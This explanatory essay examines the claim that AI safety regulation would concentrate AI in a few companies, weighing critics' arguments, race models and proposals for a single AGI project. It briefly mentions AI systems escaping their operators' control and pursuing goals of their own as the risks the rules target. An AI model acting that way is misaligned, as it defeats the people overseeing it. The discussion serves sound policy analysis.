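# Would AI safety regulation centralise AI in a few companies? The argument and its critics

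## The claim, the people who make it and the terms of the dispute

AI safety regulation is the part of AI law that aims to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking a power grid or escaping its operators' control. American lawmakers have debated such rules since 2023. Throughout that time, opponents have made the centralisation argument, which in its milder form says that the rules would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. Some opponents make a stronger form of the argument, adding that the people asking for the rules want that outcome.

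Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, made this claim at a conference in Austin on 25 September 2026. He said that what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing was "very dangerous" and that he did not want "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy" (an oligopoly is a market dominated by a few sellers). *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy* (Brock, 2026) reports that he objected to people at OpenAI and close to Anthropic funding outside groups that campaign for stronger regulation. He thought this could help a few leading companies write the industry's rules and entrench their market power. He also said that safety "is a real thing". Lonsdale runs the investment firm 8VC and has backed defence companies such as Anduril. He is also a small investor in Anthropic, so he would profit a little from the outcome he warned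 about.

Two months later, the computer scientist Yann LeCun made a more personal charge. On 22 November he wrote on X that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", and so that Amodei himself would stay in control. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the post, which also likened Amodei to the Ottoman rulers who banned printing in Arabic. LeCun was replying to a video of Amodei telling Congress that nobody can monitor or take back a model once it has been released to the public. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), dated the video to a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, more than three years earlier. Amodei had already denied the substance of the charge in July 2026, when he wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated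 for a ban on open-weights models". LeCun has interests of his own, since he led AI research at Meta, which released its Llama 2 model openly, and now chairs a new AI company, AMI Labs.

Lonsdale was complaining about influence over government. LeCun's complaint concerned one man's motive and one kind of model.

### Models, weights and thresholds

The AI models in dispute are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, which computers adjust during training on text and other data. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. They keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet, so they can monitor how customers use a model and cut off anyone who abuses it.

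An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Many of the people quoted below say "open source", which strictly covers more than the weights, but in this dispute the two terms usually mean the same thing. Open weights appeal to users because they no longer depend on the company that trained the model, but they also free criminals from that dependence. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* lists hacking, harassment and advice on weapons among the possible misuses, and gives the defenders' reply that bad people will get such models anyway and good people can use them for defence.

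Most proposals exempt small developers by setting a threshold for training computation, spending or revenue, above which a rule applies. California's SB 1047, a safety bill of 2024, covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model and also used a very high level of computing power, according to *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024). A threshold that exempts a company today may not exempt it later, and Daniel Jeffries, who ran the start-up Kentaurus AI, complained to Goldman that officials "could move the threshold up or down".

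People on both sides often say "regulation" when they mean one of four quite different things:

- Transparency laws make developers publish or report what they do about risk. Nobody needs permission to build or release a model.
- Licensing forbids a developer to train or release a model until an authority permits it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for this in 2023.
- Limits on open weights range from an outright ban on publishing them to tests that a model must pass before its developer may do so.
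- Coordination means that competing companies agree among themselves to share safety work or to slow down. Competition law can stand in the way, which is why some proposals include an antitrust exemption, a legal permission for rivals to coordinate.

These measures would affect competition in different ways. A reporting duty takes up staff time, whereas a licence requirement can keep a company out of the market altogether. A ban on publishing weights could remove a whole class of rival products without affecting a start-up that sells closed ones. An agreement to slow down might involve no new law. An argument that succeeds against one measure may therefore be weak against another.

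### From 2023 to autumn 2026

The centralisation argument developed in the months after AI companies began asking for regulation. Altman testified in May 2023, and at the end of that month he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 researchers, executives and others also signed it.

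Marc Andreessen found this suspicious. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that backs start-ups, and sat on Meta's board. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, Andreessen (2023) divided the people who wanted AI regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", labels that economists had borrowed from the American prohibition of alcohol. He described the Baptists as sincere believers that a new law will prevent disaster, and the Bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if the law gave them "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open source. He argued that the Bootleggers win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive, and that the result is regulatory capture, in which regulation ends up serving the regulated industry against the public interest. As a precedent he cited the Dodd-Frank Act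 of 2010, which Congress passed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He wrote that the same banks are now much larger.

This version of the argument doesn't require anyone to be lying about the danger. Andreessen says that the Bootleggers use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right. He also says that anyone who receives a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a Bootlegger. The scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, objected that Andreessen never examines his own motives in the same way, although he makes more money the better AI does.

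In a podcast the following month, Andreessen put the point more bluntly: "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel." He described a barrier of lawyers, lobbyists and compliance checklists, and said the lobbying targeted open source as well as start-ups. He didn't name the companies, and *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023) reports that a spokesperson for his firm declined to give examples.

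Andrew Ng made the same charge in October 2023 and, like Andreessen, named no company. Ng co-founded Google Brain, an AI research team at Google, teaches at Stanford, and runs AI Fund, which starts and finances AI companies. In Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), he says there are large technology companies that "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", so they create fear that AI will lead to human extinction. He said lobbyists used that fear to argue for laws that would greatly harm open-source developers.

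Hinton took it as an accusation against people like himself. He replied that Ng's "conspiracy theory" did not fit the fact that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. LeCun, who was still at Meta, then sided with Ng. He told Hinton that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. He warned that if those companies captured regulation, a small number of them would control AI.

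The following year, critics of SB 1047 raised the same objection, saying that the bill could concentrate AI in a few rich companies. By 2025 the accusation had reached the White House and was known as "regulatory capture". On 14 October David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, so his target was state law rather than licences or a ban on open models. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, who had written that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). The Decoder's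 *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas.

Critics applied the argument to a new proposal in September 2026, when Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all called for leading companies to slow the development of their most advanced models. Amodei wanted the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, and OpenAI disclosed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) described widespread suspicion of ulterior motives. In the conservative press, *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (Bolt, 2026) warned that regulation could cement the dominance of the largest companies. Zack Kass,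 a former OpenAI executive, said AI giants want "cartel-like policy", according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026). This was a slightly different use of "cartel" from Andreessen's. He meant one that barriers to entry would produce, while critics in 2026 were responding to competitors who openly proposed to act together.

### Who makes the argument, and what they stand to gain

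Investors and founders are prominent among the people who make the claim. They have a clear interest in it because they own, or hope to own, the companies that an entry barrier would keep out. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups, both campaigned against SB 1047.

Open-source developers share the worry, but not always the politics of others who raise it. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing open models, told Goldman that the aim of making developers more accountable was consistent with the company's earlier positions. But Jernite objected that the bill's drafters had the wrong kind of developer in mind. Public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train large models, and those models help outsiders understand the technology and regulate it well.

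Some of the critics are academics, though some also work in the industry. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, opposed the Californian bill alongside Ng, and she too has a company, World Labs, in which Andreessen Horowitz has invested.

The argument also has a version on the left. Meredith Whittaker is president of Signal, a messaging app run by a non-profit foundation, and has advised the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. In 2023 she called belief in AI's existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that Big Tech was using to "shore up their position". Andreessen sounds similar, but he wants no regulatory barriers to open source at all. Critics like Whittaker, as Business Insider explained, think that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms such as copyright theft and lost jobs. Their complaint is about which rules governments write, and they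 may well want more regulation of AI companies.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, treats the possible danger of advanced AI as a reason to spread access to it. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) argues that if advanced AI could threaten the whole species, more good researchers ought to be studying it, and that they can't do so while frontier AI is confined to a handful of private companies. He proposes an open research commons with the resources to compete at the frontier.

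Money is at stake for the other side as well. Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models, and Faisal points out that they lose a customer whenever a business adopts an open one. Anthropic also had new shareholders to consider when LeCun attacked its chief executive, because it had raised $81 billion in a stock-market flotation the week before. Its stated position on open weights would place some burdens on rivals. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei opposes a ban but wants mandatory safety testing, export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a new model on an existing model's output.

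The defenders of open weights also have commercial interests. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia, which sells to almost everyone who trains or runs models, organised an open letter against restrictions on them. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, recounts that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic did not sign. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God*, which supports the letter, calls signing it "a selfish act" because each signer benefits when it is harder for Anthropic and OpenAI to form a duopoly. It adds that consumers want the same thing.

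### The companies and the safety movement

Many statements of the centralisation argument treat the AI companies and the AI safety movement as a single actor. The movement consists of the researchers, campaigners, funders and officials who want action against catastrophic risks from AI. Some of them work at AI companies, but many do not.

The confusion has a basis in fact, because the two overlap. LeCun says that effective altruism "basically owns Anthropic". Effective altruism is a philosophical and charitable movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them think AI is among the gravest threats to humanity. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) sets out the connections. Many of Anthropic's founding staff are known to sympathise with the movement's ideas. Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, is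 married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Amodei denies being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says that its employees hold a wide range of views. In that interview, in October 2026, LeCun called Amodei "completely deluded". This is hard to reconcile with the charge of scheming he made in November, because calling Amodei deluded implies that he believes his own warnings.

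The companies and the movement have also disagreed over legislation. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy helped to fund, supported SB 1047, as did Hinton, Bengio and the youth group Encode Justice. Anthropic withheld its support that summer, and much of Big Tech opposed the bill. The center was not entirely separate from the companies, however, because its director, Dan Hendrycks, was advising Musk's company xAI at the time.

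"Big Tech" is not uniform either. When Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at one of the largest, agreed with him. Speakers' motives differ in kind, so they have to be examined one speaker at a time. Altman and Amodei run companies whose products a rule might shield from competition. A campaigner at a non-profit has no market share to defend but may depend on a grant, which Andreessen also counts as a motive.

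## The argument premise by premise

A speaker's interests are worth knowing, but most of the centralisation argument is about what rules do, and anyone can check that regardless of who is speaking. Critics seldom spell out every step. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. The AI safety movement, or the companies that use its language, want only a few developers to build advanced AI.
2. The rules they propose would exclude or hinder the other developers.
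3. AI would be less concentrated without those rules.
4. The surviving companies would be opaque, so outsiders could not tell what they were building or how dangerous it was.
5. That outcome is worse than the risks the rules reduce.

The conclusion is that lawmakers should reject the rules.

Premise 1 covers two groups, and it could be true of an AI company but false of the campaigners who want to restrain it. Premise 2 covers anything from paperwork to a ban. In *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*, the conservative columnist Ann Coulter (2026) relies on the paperwork, arguing that compliance is a fixed cost for large corporations but often a prohibitive barrier for new ones. Legal risk could have a similar effect. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches people to train AI models, said in April 2024 that if the law held developers liable for misuse of general-purpose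 models, only big businesses "with well funded legal teams" could make them (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog).

Premise 3 compares the market under a safety law with the market that would have existed without one, which nobody can observe. AI is clearly concentrated now. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), an article in the Minnesota Law Review, describes a highly innovative industry with only a few players, whose valuations have passed half a trillion dollars. In the Washington Examiner's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, the economist Sebastien Laye attributes this concentration to the cost of chips and data, and to a feedback loop in which a company with more users gathers more data and so attracts more users. These forces would operate without any safety law, so a critic who points to a concentrated market after a law has passed still has to show that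 it would have been less concentrated without the law.

Premise 4 is separate because an industry with few companies need not be opaque. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models, recommended that outside experts examine those models and that the results go to the public or to a regulator. A regulator might not understand the results, however, and the paper warned that officials without enough expertise are easier for an industry to capture.

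Premise 5 is also a comparison, which can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose a rule would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 3% to 2% but raise the chance of a lasting oligopoly from 40% to 45%. Because the increase is five times the reduction, the rule does more harm than good only if the oligopoly is more than a fifth as bad as the catastrophe. If the rule had no effect on concentration, premise 5 would fail however bad an oligopoly would be.

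People disagree widely about how bad each outcome would be. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, wrote that history suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) cites American anti-communism under Joseph McCarthy and the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed as parallels, in which the spies and terrorists were real but the measures against them restricted liberty too much. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* argues that market power can encourage innovation, and that attacking it could raise prices and lower quality in the long run. If so, an oligopoly would harm customers less, but this doesn't address the worry about political power.

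Even if all five premises are true, lawmakers could rewrite a rule instead of rejecting it. *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledges that regulation can strengthen incumbents (the companies already in a market) and says that its designers should work against this, keeping the burden lightest on developers with fewer resources. The blogger pgasawa, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, rejects the choice in the title and looks for ways to spread power through open science without giving up safety. The conclusion therefore also requires that no version of the rule would keep most of the safety while doing less damage to competition.

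### Intent, effect and capture

People who make the centralisation argument may be making any of three claims.

The intent version is that supporters of the rules are trying to keep the number of developers small. LeCun made this claim about Amodei in November 2026. Coulter makes it about the whole industry, and describes AI companies' owners as "intent on crushing their competition". This version needs premise 1 and the others too, since a plot to exclude competitors does no harm if it fails. The best evidence against it would be actions that someone with this aim would avoid, such as a company supporting a rule that burdens it more than its rivals, or campaigners insisting on exemptions for small developers. A denial, such as Amodei's on open weights, is weaker evidence because someone with this aim could easily make it, and he could oppose a ban and still favour other rules that hinder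 competitors.

In the effect version, the rules would concentrate AI whatever their supporters' motives. This version depends on premises 2, 3 and 5. Premise 4 strengthens it, because a secretive oligopoly is worse than one that outsiders can inspect. Economic evidence could refute this version. If new developers kept raising money and releasing competitive models after a law took effect, and spent only a small share of their budgets on compliance, it would be hard to argue that the law was keeping them out. Comparing them with similar developers whom the law did not cover would provide stronger evidence.

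The capture version is Andreessen's story of Baptists and Bootleggers, in which companies profit from a law that sincere campaigners demanded. Laye writes of "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats" and argues that lawmakers who lack expertise seek help from the firms they mean to regulate. An opinion article in The Wall Street Journal, which Andreessen Horowitz republished, made a similar complaint about Big Tech's influence on federal regulators after the Department of Homeland Security set up an AI safety advisory board in 2024. This version needs only premises 2, 3 and 5 and the half of premise 1 that concerns companies, plus evidence that the companies influenced the rule. A drafting record could refute it by showing, for example, that the companies fought the bill and lawmakers rejected their amendments. Scholars disagree about how much influence amounts to capture.

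Some speakers don't fit neatly into one version of the argument. Lonsdale's complaint about funding for outside campaigns is closest to the capture version, but he was not attacking the companies in general. According to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026), he said he was proud to be an investor in Anthropic. It matters which version a speaker means, because a reply to one may not answer another. For example, even if Amodei proved that he had never wanted to restrict competitors, a law he supported might still restrict them.

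Premise 1 is also less important to the argument than its prominence suggests. If premises 2, 3 and 5 are true of a rule, lawmakers have a reason to reject it even if its supporters have good motives. Motives matter more when a law leaves important details for later, because they help to predict what its supporters will ask for next. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen complained that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis and never say what would falsify it. Asking for a testable hypothesis is fair, and people who make the centralisation argument ought to provide one too, and say what would falsify it.

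### Howard's essay of 2023

Howard (2023) gave the fullest early statement of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. The essay began as a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had suggested licences as one way to enforce its standards. Howard pointed out that many of the paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google, but he based his case on the effects of regulation. The dispute was fairly friendly, as Howard received drafts of the paper before publication and one of its authors, Yo Shavit, helped him strengthen his criticism.

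Howard first claims that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that its owner will never do harm with it. A developer who has to prevent all misuse can therefore only withhold the model and sell a narrow service, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The developer's own staff can still study and change the model's weights, train it further for new tasks and use it without the restrictions customers face. Howard concludes that full access gives far more power than restricted access, and that the gap grows as models improve.

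Full access also helps a company build its next model. Better AI can produce training data and improve training methods, so the companies with the best models pull further ahead. Howard also calls licensing "a potent centralization force", because a newcomer would need permission before developing a model as good as the best existing ones. The board that granted permission might become the most powerful group in the world.

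Howard argues that rich companies and governments would then train their own models, at a cost he puts at about $100 million. Others would steal the weights, bribe or blackmail staff, or seek jobs in the companies and government departments that control access. The law-abiding public would be left with the narrow service. He thinks a gap in power this large could end in violence or the subjugation of whole societies.

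The argument depends on how powerful AI becomes, and Howard considers two cases. If progress stalls, the rules are unnecessary and might lead to some regulatory capture of a fairly valuable market, which he says "we can live with". If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, control over it becomes control over society. But misuse would also be most dangerous in this second case. Howard replies that most people would use powerful models to create and to protect, and that defenders need full access too. The balance of benefits and dangers in open weights is a separate dispute. Howard also argues that concentration itself makes society less safe, since it creates a single point of failure and a prize worth fighting over. This would change the calculation in premise 5, because a rule that raised the chance of both catastrophe and oligopoly would involve no trade-off between them.

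Howard is less clear about who would be excluded. He writes that only a small number of companies would have access to the frontier, but he also says that hundreds of companies could afford to train a model even if the cost rose to more than a billion dollars. If so, many organisations would have powerful models and the general public would not. That would concentrate power, but it would not leave the market with only three or four sellers. He also thought that models would spread despite controls, because thieves can copy weights and volunteers can train models together over the internet. That makes it harder to see how a few companies would keep their advantage.

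Premise 3 is the hardest for Howard to defend. Several of the forces he describes need no regulation, including Google's stock of data and its ability to make its own chips. He notes that in July 2023 no major commercial model had publicly available weights. The companies had made that choice themselves. In June 2026, in a post that Willison quotes, Howard complained that Anthropic was using its own top model for frontier AI research and had said it would sabotage others who tried to do the same, which he said increased the "power imbalance". Konwinski, who appears to be discussing the same policy, recounts that researchers criticised Anthropic for altering a model's behaviour without telling users, and that the company reversed course. Konwinski objected above all to the company's assumption that the decision was its to make. A company's own policy had thus produced the division between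 full and restricted access that Howard had feared.

The essay's claim that "We have time" has also aged badly. Howard cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. By June 2026 he was discussing how one might slow AI systems that help to improve themselves, although he said he would rather open that work to everyone.

Howard objected to rules that try to make models safe during development, and preferred rules about how people use them, with liability for those who cause harm. He also supported disclosure. Operators would have to declare when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, and developers might have to publish how they built their models, like a nutrition label.

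### Two invented rules

Suppose a country is considering two rules. Under a publication rule, every AI company with annual revenue above $1 billion must publish the results of its safety tests when it releases a model. Under a permit rule, nobody may train a model with more than a set amount of computing power until a government agency grants a permit. The same people could support both rules for the same reasons, so premise 1, unlike the other premises, doesn't distinguish between them.

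| Premise | Publication rule | Permit rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2. The rule excludes or hinders other developers | Fails: smaller companies owe nothing, and larger ones need no permission | Holds for anyone who needs a permit and cannot get one |
| 3. AI would be less concentrated without the rule | Fails, or very nearly | Holds if the agency turns away developers who could have competed |
| 4. The surviving companies would be opaque | Fails for safety tests, though companies may keep other secrets | May hold: the agency could learn things that the public does not |
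| 5. The outcome is worse than the risks the rule reduces | Fails, because the rule adds little or no concentration | Open: the answer depends on how much the rule changes each danger |

The publication rule could even help newcomers slightly, because they could learn from their larger rivals' tests. A new company with billions from investors but few sales would be exempt, which would leave a gap in safety but hardly hinder entry. A company above the threshold could still publish its model's weights if it also published the test results. But if lawmakers lowered the threshold to zero and prescribed tests that cost $50 million each, the rule would keep small developers out, even though it still required only publication.

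The permit rule's effect on competition depends largely on how many companies could afford to train a model in the first place. If ten companies have the money and the agency approves four, the rule removes six competitors. If only four have the money and all four get permits, it removes none. The second result may not last, because computing power gets cheaper and a fixed threshold will eventually cover developers who could not have afforded to train a model above it when lawmakers wrote the rule.

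An approval system would not necessarily benefit incumbents. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, on the prospect of the US government deciding which companies may use frontier models. Ball argued that developers have only a few months after a release before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay costs them money. An agency that was slow to approve releases could hurt the leading companies while keeping others out.

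Some opponents would reject the publication rule because they expect it to lead to the permit rule. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, made this kind of objection in August 2026. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports his warning that voluntary standards and tests before release could become mandatory under "a FINRA for AI". FINRA is the body through which the American securities industry regulates its own brokers. This may happen, but the objection needs the further premise that passing the mild rule makes the strict one more likely. Passing it could instead make permits less likely, since published tests might reassure legislators who would otherwise vote for them. Even if Sacks is right, the harm to competition would come from the permits, and lawmakers could pass the publication rule with a clause that ruled out permits.

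### Motives and effects

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. In this dispute, people commit it when they infer what a rule will do from what its supporters want. Andreessen wrote that the position of people who fear AI was so unscientific and extreme that he would "question their motives as well". If their position is unscientific, that is already a reason to doubt it, and their motives add little. Faisal reports LeCun's charge that Amodei left OpenAI because he would not have control there. That charge is about Amodei's character, and even if it is true, it is not evidence of whether a particular law would keep a start-up from training a model.

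Coulter's history shows how the inference can go wrong. She recalls that Philip Morris, which had about half of the American cigarette market, lobbied for a tobacco law that banned free samples and branded merchandise, both of which might have helped new brands. Even if she is right about the company's motive, we would still need to look at market shares to judge the law's effect on competition. A law that protected Philip Morris might also have reduced smoking.

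Her airline example is better evidence because it shows what happened when rules were removed. Established airlines warned that competition would make flying dangerous, but after deregulation in 1978 fares fell and fatal crashes became rarer. However, Congress removed controls on fares and routes while keeping safety regulation, and airlines still need a safety certificate to fly passengers. The example is therefore much stronger evidence against rules that limit the number of competitors than against safety rules.

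Motives have some value as evidence, because a company that lobbies for a rule probably expects to gain from it. That is a good reason to read the text closely. But the company may want a better reputation or protection from a harsher law, rather than weaker competition. Accounts also differ on which rules large companies want. Coulter says that large corporations love regulation, while Laye reports that whenever he asked who was lobbying for lighter rules on AI, the answer was the largest firms. If a company's support for a policy proved that the policy protected it from competition, both strict and light rules would entrench the same companies.

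Supporters of regulation can make the opposite mistake and infer from good motives that a rule will have good effects. Konwinski calls many leaders of frontier companies thoughtful and serious, but adds that "good intentions are not a governance system". Suppose that an agency full of conscientious officials, none of whom has ever worked for an AI company, decides to grant permits only to developers that have run large models safely for two years. No new company could qualify, even though many people would find the rule a sensible precaution.

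## Does the safety movement want few AI developers?

Members of the AI safety movement have debated in print since at least 2013 how many developers of advanced AI there should be. Some of their writing supports the suspicion that they want only a few.

### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, published it two years before OpenAI was founded.

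In the model, each team has a random level of capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses how safe to be, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins the race. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

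In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth se, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), and if that formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. A larger n therefore means less caution, because each team is less likely to win and its cut in precautions only adds danger if it does.

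Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5. At μ = 1, the most a team could gain from greater skill equals its gain from dropping all its precautions. At μ = 5, skill matters five times as much.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
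|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it can be only as cautious as its lead over the runner-up allows, and that lead tends to be narrower when there are more teams. More teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take large risks, and five teams are unlikely all to be weak, so the winner is probably strong and careful. With enmity between teams at 0.5, five teams become safer than two once μ, which measures how much skill matters, passes about 3.8.

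Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams would be "to encourage groups to merge". They thought that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations. This directly supports the charge that people in the movement have wanted fewer developers.

The model gives less support to the charge that the safety movement wants to crush start-ups. When capabilities are public, the winner's caution depends only on the gap between the top two teams, so closing down a team known to be in tenth place would not affect it. The model also leaves out what critics of concentration fear most, because it counts any AI that works as its makers intended as a success, even if they use it to rule everyone else. Enmity measures how much the other teams would mind, but the model doesn't count how much anyone outside the race would.

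### Proposals for a single project

Some people in the safety movement have proposed that a single project develop advanced AI. The most detailed plan comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should prepare for very advanced AI. Its paper *An international project to develop AGI* proposes giving one project "at least a short-term monopoly" on developing artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. A project without competitors could slow down at dangerous moments, develop less dangerous uses of AI first and protect its model weights more easily.

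The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to making advanced chips. They would ban frontier training outside the project. Under the draft treaty, nobody in a member country could train a model using more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs) without the project's approval. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work and would pay for much larger training runs. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. According to the plan, one attraction for the United States is that it could "entrench its dominance in AI".

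This is strong evidence for the critics, but the plan is also meant to stop any one country from controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights, and its leaders could shut down the project's data centres. A companion piece, Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, explains the worry behind these safeguards, which is that the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice. If anyone is going to have that much power, the author would rather it were a coalition of democracies than one company or one president.

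The author was only tentatively in favour, and became more hesitant after writing the plan, partly because of a growing belief that ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which introduces the plan and related papers, says that most of the work belongs to a line of research Forethought does not expect to continue. Another paper in the series argues that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI research, and leave others free to develop useful ones such as forecasting.

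Many more people in the movement want to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, later compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. The urn may contain a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If each attempt to build AGI is a draw, more projects mean more chances of a black ball. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper that Howard criticised in 2023, also gave the rapid spread of dangerous capabilities as a reason for regulating.

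This concern doesn't always lead to fewer developers, since a government could let twenty companies train powerful models if all of them kept the weights secure. But it does put people who worry about the spread of weapons in conflict with companies that publish their weights, including small ones. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave failing safety grades to the French company Mistral, the Chinese company DeepSeek and Musk's xAI in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Mistral complained in July 2026 that the grading penalised open models, and warned of "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A bad grade doesn't keep a company out of the market, though, and the same index criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google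 DeepMind and Meta for seeking military work that they had once banned.

### The case against concentration, from inside the movement

Forethought has also published one of the fullest arguments against a single project, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Davidson and Hadshar expect one Western project to mean less racing between Western companies than several would. They are unsure how it would affect the race with China, which might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up. They are also unsure how it would affect the risk of theft, because a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on them, but would attract more determined attackers.

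Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. No rival would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose its wrongdoing. The project would face less pressure to sell good AI cheaply, so everyone else would have less of it. It would also work more closely with the American government, because the president would not have to divide limited attention between several projects. Rules could limit some of this, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But a project with that much power could later ignore the rules, whereas a company with competitors would have to keep selling.

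Their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, although they call the question very uncertain. They put the chance of doom from AI systems that pursue goals of their own below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and accept that a higher estimate could change their conclusion. They also object that a single project might be much slower because of bureaucracy and weaker innovation, but people who think humanity needs more time could count the delay as a benefit.

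Davidson and Hadshar suggest that a developer threatening to pull far ahead should be required to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It might also have to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Someone who wanted to protect a market leader would be unlikely to propose this. But they also mention the option of requiring developers to get a central body's approval before training much more capable AI. Howard would object to that no matter how many companies received approval.

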